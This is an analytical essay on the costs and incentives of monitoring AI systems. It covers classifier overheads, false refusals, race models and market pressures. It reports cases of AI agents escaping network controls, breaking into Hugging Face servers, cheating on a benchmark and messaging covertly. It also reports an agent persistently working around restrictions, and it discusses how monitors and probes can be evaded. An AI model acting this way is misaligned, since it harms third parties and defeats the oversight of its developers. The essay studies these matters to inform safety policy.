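Monitoring can slow a service down even when there is plenty of compute. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues explain that a small classifier can read a question at the same time as the main model, without delaying the first word of the answer. A second stage of monitoring adds a delay, but only for the few requests that reach it. When checking answers, a separate classifier runs at least one step behind the main model, while a probe can score the answer as the model writes it.

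For agents, the delays can be much longer. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its system detecting something concerning. When the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. An agent could therefore continue for up to an hour after the first sign of trouble. Stopping it sooner would limit the damage but interrupt more legitimate work. Pausing a training run on 10,000 chips wastes 10,000 chip-hours every hour, unless the company can quickly find another use for the chips.

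A false refusal uses very little compute, but it can lose the company a customer. On a service with 10 million requests a day, the increase of 0.38 percentage points that Sharma and colleagues measured would mean about 38,000 additional refusals a day. At the 0.05 percent of Anthropic's newer system, there would be about 5,000. Multi-stage checking helps avoid false refusals because a request flagged by mistake at the first stage is checked again before it can be refused. In Anthropic's system, the probe sent about 110 requests for further checking for every one the system refused.

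Some customers get far more refusals than the average. Kramár and colleagues had security experts collect harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax worked. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged one in seven of them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, even with all the detectors set to the same refusal rate on general conversations. A system with a low overall refusal rate can therefore still serve biologists and security engineers poorly, and they may be among the customers with the most to gain from a capable model.

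Monitoring also takes a lot of people's time. A probe reads the internal activity of one model, so engineers generally have to train and test it again for each new model. They also have to build it into the software that runs the model, which Alfano and colleagues did for two widely used programs, vLLM and SGLang. To test the last of Anthropic's four systems, people spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it. Once a monitor is running, somebody has to be available to respond to its alerts.

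Building a better monitor can also take considerable compute. Kramár and colleagues found that training a probe directly on very long inputs took 22 times as much compute as training it on short ones. They avoided most of the extra compute by designing probes that learned from short inputs and still worked on long ones. Compute used to develop monitors counts as safety research, so monitoring overhead doesn't include it.

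OpenAI writes that securing its research systems "has incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Much of this came from moving work into isolated environments and closing off network connections, which the 20 percent overhead does not include. Some of these changes were necessary even without expanded monitoring, so not all of the cost and delay should be attributed to monitoring.

The loss of privacy is harder to measure. Monitoring all traffic means processing every customer's conversations, including medical questions and confidential company documents. A probe can do this and keep only a score, but a second stage needs the text, and an employee may eventually read it. Developers also want to train their detectors on real conversations, because invented ones may differ from what people write. Kramár and colleagues used real traffic after removing personal information. Sharma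 and colleagues paid contractors to supply harmless examples instead of using customer conversations. This protects customers better, though it may prepare the classifier less well for real requests.

### What cheaper monitoring may miss

In a two-stage monitor, the stronger model never receives what the first stage classifies as harmless. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that even a slightly weaker first stage could give attackers a significant advantage. Attackers can search for requests that the first stage misses, whereas an ordinary test measures only its performance on a fixed set of examples. The researchers add that probes may be less robust than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because a probe depends on the model that the attacker is trying to manipulate.

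The 2026 results make this less worrying for chemical and biological weapons. The Anthropic system that used the least compute had the lowest rate of serious failures, and no tester found a universal jailbreak for it. It probably did well because it bases its final decision on both the second classifier's score and the probe's, giving them nearly equal weight. The mistakes of a classifier and a probe overlap less than those of two separate classifiers, so each can catch some of what the other misses.

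Still, one serious failure in 198,000 attempts and two in 226,000 are far too few to show that either system is safer. The researchers also changed the questions and the rewards during testing, and the systems protected different models. The tests do support the claim that the system using less compute was not dramatically worse than the one using 40 times as much. They do not prove that no universal jailbreak exists. Testers outside the reward programme found some for the earlier two-stage system, with considerable effort and automated tools, after those inside the programme had found none.

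The evidence on cyberattacks is less reassuring. Every detector that Kramár and colleagues tested missed some known jailbreaks, and they write that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. The much better result for Beam is probably due partly to how Alfano and colleagues trained and tested their probe. They trained it on more than a million passages that a language model had labelled under the company's own policy, and the same kind of labelling determined what counted as harmful in the test. Kimi K3 may simply have classified harm by a different standard. Still, the result suggests that a small detector with a lot of relevant training can outperform a large model with much less.

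Alfano and colleagues also replayed a set of earlier attacks on Beam. The probe reduced the attacks' estimated success rate from 8.27 percent to 0.56 percent, counting an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it before the end of the answer. The attackers had not been trying to evade this probe, so the replay cannot show how well it would work against attackers who were.

The same spending on monitoring agents may also become less effective. OpenAI's investigators rely partly on an agent's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that better basic training and some design changes increased how much a model can do without writing its reasoning down, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase how well it can control what it writes. Both are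 imperfect measures of the risk to monitoring, but OpenAI's researchers conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor in this way. To detect as much as before, a company would then have to learn more from the agent's actions and internal activity, which might require larger investigators or more frequent escalation.

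## Why a company can gain by spending less on monitoring

The argument that AI companies will monitor too little rests on four premises. Monitoring uses chips that could earn money or speed up research. Much of the harm it prevents would fall on people outside the company. Companies that spend less on monitoring can charge less or move faster, which puts pressure on their rivals to cut it too. And managers see the costs of monitoring every day but rarely see the harm it prevents. There is good evidence for the first two premises, but how strongly competition pushes companies to cut monitoring is still mostly conjecture.

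### Lost revenue

Suppose a company earns 100 in revenue and spends 50 on inference, of which 5 percent, or 2.5, goes to safety classifiers. If the company has chips to spare, removing the classifiers saves at most 2.5, and only if it can stop paying for the chips it no longer needs.

If chips are scarce, the company does better to keep them and sell what they produce. The other 47.5 of inference brings in all of the revenue, so the freed chips would bring in

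2.5 × 100 / 47.5 ≈ 5.3.

Revenue minus inference costs then rises from 50 to 55.3, compared with 52.5 if the company only saves the money. The shortage roughly doubles the cost of the classifiers, because each chip brings in about twice as much revenue as the company pays for it.

This assumes that new customers would pay as much as existing ones. That is plausible while many business customers run into usage limits, but a company might have to lower its prices to sell 5 percent more. The gain also shrinks as classifiers become more efficient. If they used 1 percent of inference compute, removing them would add only about 1.0 in revenue.

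Epoch AI's Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Gan calculates that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of such spending in the first half of the year. If that share held, serving them cost up to $2.7 billion in the quarter, and classifiers at 5 percent of that would cost up to $135 million. The true figure is probably well below that, since only some models had classifiers that expensive, but it is still enough for a finance department to question.

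### Slower research

A company can also give the freed chips to its researchers. Ryan Greenblatt offers a rough formula for what they would gain in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from an AI safety research organisation:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Software progress means better methods, as opposed to larger training runs. Labour is how fast the company's staff work, including the help they get from AI, and compute is the computing power they have for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, says the formula multiplies the two because ideas are of little use without chips to test them on, and extra chips add little once the good ideas run out.

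If a company gives up 5 percent of its research compute and keeps the same staff, its progress slows by about 2.3 percent (0.95^0.45 ≈ 0.977), which is about eight days in a year.

The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt also finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for compute, and these would make the slowdown 1.5 or 3.5 percent. He attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs rather than better methods. If those runs keep all their chips, a 2.3 percent slowdown in software progress slows overall progress by about 1.5 percent.

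Monitoring a company's own agents can use more compute than this. Suppose agents use 25 units of a 50-unit research budget, and monitoring adds 20 percent to the agents' compute, which is OpenAI's estimate for its own system. The monitors then use 5 units, a tenth of the budget, and software progress slows by about 4.6 percent.

Companies may be more tempted to take chips from monitors as AI does more of the research. Tadepalli argues that when AI speeds up a company's researchers, the company has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. According to the formula, doubling labour makes an extra chip-hour worth about 46 percent more, because more good ideas are waiting to be tested. A company whose agents do much of its research therefore has more activity to monitor and more to gain from using the monitors' chips for something else.

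How much eight days matter depends on what a company gains by being first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at OpenAI, describes several advantages. The leader can keep its methods secret, attract customers who then find it difficult to switch, and secure scarce hardware, data and staff before its rivals do.

Coming later also has advantages. A follower can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and it may face clearer regulation. Askell and her co-authors cite work arguing that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. They therefore present their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios, in which the leader has at least a moderate advantage. If AI companies turn out to gain little from a small lead, they have only a weak reason to move compute from monitoring to research.

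Leading AI companies behave as though speed matters. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares at valuations of trillions of dollars and face pressure to justify those valuations with steadily better models. This pressure is evidence of what investors expect, but it does not establish whether a lead of a week or two would change who wins.

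### Harm that falls on outsiders

A company has an incentive to monitor too little when it pays for the whole monitor but would bear only part of the harm that the monitor prevents. Cost alone does not create this incentive. Car manufacturers, for example, fit brakes even though brakes add to the price of a car.

Let S be what the company saves each year by removing a monitor, H the expected harm that the monitor prevents, and a the share of that harm that the company would bear. A company that cares only about profit removes the monitor when

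S > a × H.

Society is better off keeping the monitor whenever H is larger than S. The company therefore gains by removing a worthwhile monitor whenever S is between a × H and H.

Suppose a monitor costs $100 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by half a percentage point. It prevents expected harm of $500 million a year. If the company would bear a tenth of the damage, the monitor is worth only $50 million a year to it. Removing the monitor would then leave the company $50 million a year better off and everyone else $450 million a year worse off. The company would keep the monitor if it expected to bear more than a fifth of the damage.

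One reason the company's share of the losses can be small is that it can't lose more than it has. A company worth $10 billion loses at most $10 billion, whether it causes $10 billion or $1 trillion in damage. Askell and colleagues point out that companies may therefore give too little weight to the worst outcomes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of whether insurers could police AI companies, likewise treats the prospect of insolvency as distorting a company's choices about catastrophic risk. It adds that a race for market dominance has a similar effect.

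A company can also gain because victims may be unable to show who harmed them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. One of its examples is non-consensual intimate images, which cause victims psychological and social harm. As Askell and colleagues observe, some of the people harmed may not be born yet. Those people can't sue or stop buying the product.

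A large enough catastrophe would also hurt the company and its customers. Askell and colleagues do not count harm to the company itself as an externality, though they think the company could still give it too little weight.

Economists have long accepted that businesses do too little about harm to outsiders when nobody makes them pay for it, and pollution is the standard example. But nobody has good estimates of a or H for an AI monitor, so the example above shows how a company could underspend, but not whether any company does.

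Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain by reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make those companies bear much of the cost of failure. Mills reports that President Trump and others expect the threat of civil or criminal liability to have a similar effect on AI companies. This threat could raise *a* considerably, at least for harm that a court can trace to a company and that the company can afford to pay for.

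The people who run AI companies also care about more than profit. Askell and colleagues assume a purely profit-driven company to study a bad case, but they write that they do not find this assumption plausible and worry that talking about companies this way could make it come true. A manager who would be horrified by a biological attack may keep a monitor that loses money. The argument then depends on how long such managers can keep these monitors when their competitors do not.

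### When a rival removes its classifiers

Amodei raises this worry about classifiers for biological weapons. He credits some other companies with introducing them, but says that not all have and that nothing requires a company to keep them. He fears "a prisoner's dilemma where companies can defect and lower their costs by removing classifiers", and calls this a classic problem of negative externalities.

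Removing classifiers can create both a prisoner's dilemma and an externality, but these are different problems. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company gains by removing its classifiers whatever the others do, yet all end up worse off than if they had all kept them. An externality requires only that outsiders bear some of the harm, so the companies may be better off when all of them remove their classifiers.

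Suppose two companies would each save 5 by removing their classifiers. If only one does so, it can also lower its prices and take 2 in profit from the other. Each unprotected model exposes both companies to an expected loss, because an incident could lead to lawsuits, lost customers or harsh new rules for the whole industry. The table shows the change in one company's profit, compared with both keeping their classifiers.

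| What the companies do | Expected loss of 4 per unprotected model | Expected loss of 1 per unprotected model |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep classifiers | 0 | 0 |
| Only this company removes them | +3 | +6 |
| Only the rival removes them | −6 | −3 |
| Both remove them | −3 | +3 |

A company does better by removing its classifiers, whatever its rival does. When the expected loss is 4, both companies therefore remove them and lose 3. Both would prefer a norm that made them keep their classifiers, provided each could check that the other was complying.

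When the expected loss is 1, both companies gain 3 by removing their classifiers. Neither wants a norm, even if each unprotected model also causes 20 in expected harm to outsiders, because that harm does not reduce their profits. Only outside pressure, such as a law or liability for the damage, would change the result.

Which column is more realistic probably depends on the danger. If terrorists used a chatbot to build a biological weapon, the whole AI industry would probably suffer, so companies have some reason to want a common standard for preventing this. Fake intimate images mostly hurt the people in them, so an industry that could profit from looser checks on such images would have little reason to restrain itself.

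What a company gains by cutting monitoring also depends on how much of the savings it keeps. If companies compete hard on price, removing all the classifiers mainly benefits customers, through lower prices, while the companies bear the added risk. The companies would then have good reason to want a norm, and it would cost them little, since they could all raise their prices together. In a chip shortage, companies need not cut prices much, because each can already sell nearly everything it produces. They then keep more of the savings and have less reason to want a norm.

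Cheaper classifiers would help in both cases. Amodei writes that Anthropic will keep making its classifiers more efficient and that it may make sense for companies to share such advances. If removing classifiers saved only 1 instead of 5, a company facing an expected loss of 4 would do better to keep them whatever its rival did. With an expected loss of 1, each company would still be tempted to remove them, but both would be worse off if both did, so they would have a reason to agree on a norm.

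Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make such cooperation more likely:

- The companies trust each other.
- They all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A company that cooperates alone loses little.
- A company that breaks ranks gains little.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

Sharing a cheap classifier improves two of these, because it reduces both the penalty for being the only company to keep classifiers and the reward for removing them. Cooperation here means maintaining an acceptable level of safety while still competing over everything else. That limit matters because competition often benefits the public. Companies would also like to cooperate to end price wars, and competition law exists partly to stop them from doing so.

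Competition can also push companies towards more safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that sells access to its AI to other businesses. Unsafe behaviour costs those businesses money, so the AI company can charge them more for a safer model. Competition among the businesses generally raises how much the AI company invests in safety. This is a good reason to expect monitoring against harm that costs customers money, such as an agent deleting their files, but a much weaker reason to expect monitoring against harm to anyone else.

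Amodei's warning is a forecast, and he names no company that has removed its classifiers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is limited evidence on how well these work in the long term. Several companies introduced classifiers without being required to, which counts somewhat against the warning. But the warning could not be tested when classifiers were new, and the harder test comes when a company is short of chips and losing customers to a rival that doesn't use classifiers.

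### Formal models of the race

Mathematical models can show what would follow if rivalry worked as this argument assumes. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

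Each team's capability varies randomly between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is large, capability matters much more for winning than skipping precautions does. The model also includes enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing. When e is 0, a team is happy for anyone to build a safe AI, and when it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose n teams choose their safety levels without knowing anyone's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety slightly, by ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. It also raises the chance of causing a disaster by ε/n, since it wins one time in n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

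s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n).

The teams choose full safety if μ is at least e × n. When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the chance is 80 percent. If enmity (e) falls to 0.5, the chance drops to zero for two teams and to 60 percent for five.

All the teams in this example would prefer that everyone choose full safety, because each of the n teams would still have a 1-in-n chance of winning and nobody would risk a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues are therefore describing a prisoner's dilemma. Their model leaves out harm to the public, and including it would make the result worse without changing the teams' choices.

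In more recent models, too, having more rivals usually increases the danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. In this model, when the same total resources are spread over more companies, more of those resources go to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

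Once more than a certain number of companies are racing to build AGI, they keep going even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well compete and hope to win. By this reasoning, executives can sincerely call AI dangerous and still spend billions on building it.

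In this model, extra resources always speed up the arrival of AGI, but whether they make it more dangerous depends on the number of companies. With only a few competitors, giving each company more resources may lead to a safer outcome. So companies may not neglect safety simply because chips are scarce. More chips might reduce the pressure to cut monitoring in a small industry but intensify the race in a crowded one.

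The model assumes that companies see enormous value in being first and that AGI could cause a catastrophe. Some AI executives describe their own industry this way. Readers who expect AI to develop like other software, with several profitable companies and no decisive winner, have little reason to accept the results.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much of the danger comes from rivalry and how much from the externality. Gan considers three companies that compete for a commercial prize, where a catastrophe at any one of them would wipe out all three. Each company counts only a third of the danger its own research adds, because the other two would bear the rest. The table compares four situations.

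| Situation | Share of compute for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Companies compete and count a third of the danger they add | 50% | 75% |
| Companies compete but count all the danger they add | 3.1% | 33% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| One rule sets the research share for all three | 0.06% | 6% |

Rivalry and the externality reinforce each other. A company that counts only a third of the danger will accept three times as much danger for the same advantage over its rivals. Removing either one therefore eliminates much of the risk, which suggests that liability could help even if the race continued.

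The percentages are not forecasts. The 75 percent figure comes from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Gan chose the strength of the rivalry to make the companies spend half of their compute on capability research, so the model isn't independent evidence that rivalry is strong. With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, rivalry accounts for less of the difference between racing and a common rule. Its share, which Gan averages over the two orders of removing the problems, falls from about 65 percent to 44 percent.

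Gan's assumptions illustrate why a small lead can be tempting. Under them, a one-month lead multiplies a company's odds against each rival by about 1.08. A company that took 5 percent more compute for research might gain a lead of eight days in a year, which would raise its chance of winning from 33.3 to about 33.8 percent. If the prize were worth a trillion dollars, that increase would be worth around $5 billion.

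The models differ on what happens when one company shows restraint. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a company can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, the response depends on how much the prize is worth compared with what a company keeps if it loses. With three nearly level companies, the others slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what a loser keeps, and speed up if it is worth less. Even when they slow down, they go only part of the way, so one careful company achieves much less than a common rule.

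Companies may sometimes restrain themselves without government intervention. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that can adjust their speed at any time, from a complete pause to a full race. Once their technology outruns progress in safety, they risk a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the firms are level and their technology is only slightly ahead of safety, both can pause until safety catches up. If the technology is far ahead, they race. Racing at full speed can also remain stable when safety advances almost as fast as the technology, so progress in safety research does not guarantee restraint.

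Whether knowing rivals' capabilities makes a race more dangerous also depends on the model. Armstrong and colleagues find that it does. With two bitter rivals, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent when each learns the other's capability, because the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, and leads are often small. But Gan notes that when firms can keep adjusting, hidden capabilities make a slow pace harder to sustain. The results probably differ because teams that choose once can use information only to exploit or defend a lead, whereas firms that choose repeatedly can use it to check that a rival is still holding back.

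None of these models includes a monitor. Safety either slows a company down or, in Gan's model, takes a fixed 5 percent of compute. When Gan raises that share to 25 percent for every company, the companies increase capability research from 50 to 75 percent of compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 53.6 percent. But Gan's companies place no value on serving customers, so they can stop serving them to keep racing. A real company needs the revenue and could not increase capability research by so much.

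*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports that falling behind led players in a 2026 experiment to make more unsafe choices. Players also tended to copy their opponent's previous move. They made fewer unsafe choices when the risk to themselves was highest, though the statistical estimates for this are imprecise. The results fit the idea that one company's cuts can spread to others. But they come from a simplified game, and the managers of an AI company face lawyers, reporters and worried employees as well as a rival.

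### Visible costs and invisible benefits

Companies in these models usually know how dangerous their choices are, but real companies have to guess. They have much better information about the downsides of monitoring. An engineer can look up how many chips a classifier uses and how long it delays an answer. A customer whose harmless question the system refuses may complain or leave, but the company gets no such report of an attack that monitoring prevented.

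Experience does not correct underspending on monitoring when disasters are rare. Suppose a company has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster each year without a monitor and a 0.5 percent chance with one. Its chance of going ten years with no disaster is almost as high without the monitor (about 90 percent) as with it (about 95 percent). A manager who removed the monitor would probably see costs fall and nothing bad happen, and might reasonably conclude that the monitor had been useless.

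Askell and colleagues expect the safety of AI systems to be very hard to measure, even for the people who build them. An overconfident company may monitor too little without consciously trading anyone's safety for profit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes competing AI companies as largely taking a "we'll deal with it when we get there" approach to catastrophic risks. Liability would not fully correct for overconfidence, because a company that believes a disaster is almost impossible will not worry much about paying for it.

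Customers have even less information. Someone choosing between two chatbots can compare their prices, speed and answers but can't tell how closely each company watches for users trying to make weapons. Askell and colleagues argue that customers who can't judge a system's risk won't adjust what they are willing to pay for it. Waiting for failures to show which system is safer is risky if the first failure could be catastrophic.

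Companies can measure some of the benefits of monitoring by paying people to attack their models and comparing the results with and without a classifier, as Anthropic has done. Such tests show how often a classifier stops an attack. The value of the monitor also depends on how many real users would have tried an attack and how many of those would have gone on to hurt anybody, which the tests don't measure.

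There is less direct evidence for this premise than for the costs. Nobody has published a study of how AI companies decide their monitoring budgets. OpenAI's expansion of internal monitoring in August 2026 is consistent with the premise, since it came just after a security incident had made the danger visible. But the hacking skills of the company's next model may have influenced the decision more.

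## Why a company may pay for monitoring without being made to

A company can also lose money by monitoring too little. In the earlier example, a company gained by removing a $100 million monitor because it would bear only $50 million of the harm that the monitor prevented. If the monitor also brings the company some other benefit, B, such as fewer interruptions to its research, the company gains by removing it only when

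S > a × H + B.

In the example, a benefit of more than $50 million a year would justify keeping the monitor. OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 gives some idea of how large such benefits can be and when companies act on them.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls that should have kept them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this.

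The agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on these looked for answers elsewhere. They also found an unauthorised way to exchange messages, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

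OpenAI already had monitors that read its agents' written reasoning. They covered many of its most advanced training runs and most use of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This may overstate how well the monitoring would work on an unfamiliar incident, because OpenAI had by then used its knowledge of this one to make the monitoring better at detecting such behaviour.

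More monitoring compute might not have been enough. Axios reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that the on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission. According to OpenAI, the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the agents' messages were.

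### What OpenAI stopped, and what it cost

OpenAI announced most of the resulting stoppages on 18 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two weeks later, gives the date the largest run restarted.

| Work | When it stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Inference in research clusters, where models could run code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the incident | In a restricted form fairly quickly, then case by case |
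| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | After the incident | After two weeks, on a smaller scale |
| Work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | 7 August | Gradually, as teams moved it to more secure systems |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold by 18 August | 28 August |

On 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Work on customer products continued throughout. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, says this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety.

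OpenAI had another reason besides the incident. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. Forlini notes that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at this level while it worked out further safeguards. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident, and the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

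The dates help separate the two causes. The halt to research inference and the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident, while the requirement to monitor all of Astra's work with tools followed the finding of 7 August. OpenAI would therefore probably have expanded monitoring somewhat even without the incident.

By early August, OpenAI had used 3 million GPU-hours to investigate the incident, with its agents searching more than 7 billion log entries. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that three infrastructure experts valued this compute at between $4 million and $15 million, depending on the chips, and gives about $7 million as a safe guess. OpenAI may have taken the compute from its existing research budget instead of buying more. The amount is small for a company of this size. If the chips were H100s, all the compute that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI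 had at the end of 2025 would supply 3 million GPU-hours in less than two hours.

The stoppages could easily have wasted more compute than the investigation used. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs to train Astra. If a run on 100,000 GPUs stopped for two weeks, the company would lose about 34 million GPU-hours, 11 times what the investigation used. The real loss was probably smaller, because OpenAI could use the idle chips for other work.

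### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic published a 186-page risk report on 14 August, four days before OpenAI announced its pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Anthropic held that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in the report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company was not slowing development broadly, although it had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low".

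The same report gave a reason to doubt the safeguards were sufficient. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes eleven months in which Anthropic had already built a safeguard but was not running it on contractors' chats with its models.

Anthropic had also paused more than its position suggested. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), it disclosed that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly halted its own tests. It had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models train, for several weeks. These pauses followed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during testing. The pauses were consistent with Anthropic's earlier position, because it did not pause its most capable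 models altogether, but the two companies behaved more alike than their public statements implied. They also had the same gap in monitoring. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it only reviewed a sample of the records afterwards.

### Avoiding stoppages

Monitoring can save as much compute as it uses if it prevents a long interruption. Suppose a company's agents occupy 10,000 chips all year and monitoring adds 20 percent. The monitors then use 2,000 chips, or about 17.5 million chip-hours a year. Keeping 100,000 chips from standing idle for two weeks once every two years would save about as much.

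This motive applies to any failure serious enough to halt research, including an agent damaging the company's own systems or breaking into someone else's. It does not apply to harm that nobody traces to the company or that the company would not stop work for. Much of OpenAI's loss from the August stoppages came from its own decision to stop. A more reckless company could have carried on, so it would have saved much less by preventing an incident. Even OpenAI's decision was not automatic, since several safety experts had told Fortune (2026) by late July that the company's own policies should already have forced it to pause the models involved.

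### Permission to release a strong model

A company that makes safeguards a condition of release has a strong reason to finish them, because it cannot sell the model until it does. Anthropic calls this "an internal forcing function" in explaining its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for dangerous models. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was at the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release, and it released the model two days later. Those safeguards included monitoring that can stop a customer's agent mid-task.

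The weakness is that each company writes its own conditions, so a company under pressure can change the rule instead of building the safeguard. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outstripped the company's ability to control them, but rolled back this promise in February 2026. OpenAI is rewriting its own framework.

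Release conditions cover the dangers a company chooses to list, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. They apply much less to models that stay inside the company. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never going to be released, so no launch depended on monitoring it. Anthropic likewise used its unreleased Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data.

### Agents that need fewer approvals

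Employees can supervise an agent by approving its actions one at a time, but this takes up much of the time the agent was meant to save. If an agent issues 300 commands a day and an engineer needs half a minute to check each, the approvals take two and a half hours. A monitor that handles the routine cases makes the agent more useful.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some employees use a model designed to work alone for very long periods. When the model met a restriction, it often kept looking for a way around it, where earlier models had given up. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause the work and ask the user to check it. When OpenAI replayed earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then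 restored limited access.

This is good evidence that a company will pay for monitoring to get a valuable agent back into use. But the motive is strongest where an employee would otherwise have to watch the agent, and weaker in automated tests, which run thousands of times with nobody approving each step. OpenAI published its account of the new monitor on 20 July, the day it connected the Hugging Face breach to its own unmonitored tests. The motive also gives a company no reason to guard against a user who wants the agent to cause harm, since that user would approve every step.

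### Business customers

Business customers have reason to pay more for an agent that does not delete their files, but it is unclear how much they will pay for monitoring in particular. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports a survey of 820 people who make decisions about AI platforms, in which the leading measures of success were productivity, at 55 percent, and lower costs, at 51 percent. Futurum Group also sees buyers focusing more on reliability and security, but the survey figures are weak evidence of whether they would choose a more closely monitored model.

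Customers also dislike some safeguards. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Restrictions can also lead a customer to take its business elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reports that the US Department of War moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models after a dispute over military use of Claude. That dispute was about how the customer could use the model, so it is only indirect evidence about monitoring.

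The wish to win and keep customers doesn't give a developer a reason to monitor for harm to other people, unless the customers could be blamed for it. It may even discourage the developer from checking whether a large customer is misusing a model.

### Legal exposure and investors

The Alabama attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August over the Hugging Face incident, and Axios reports that other states asked the company to preserve documents. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reports that several states had already subpoenaed the company in June over the safety of ChatGPT's users.

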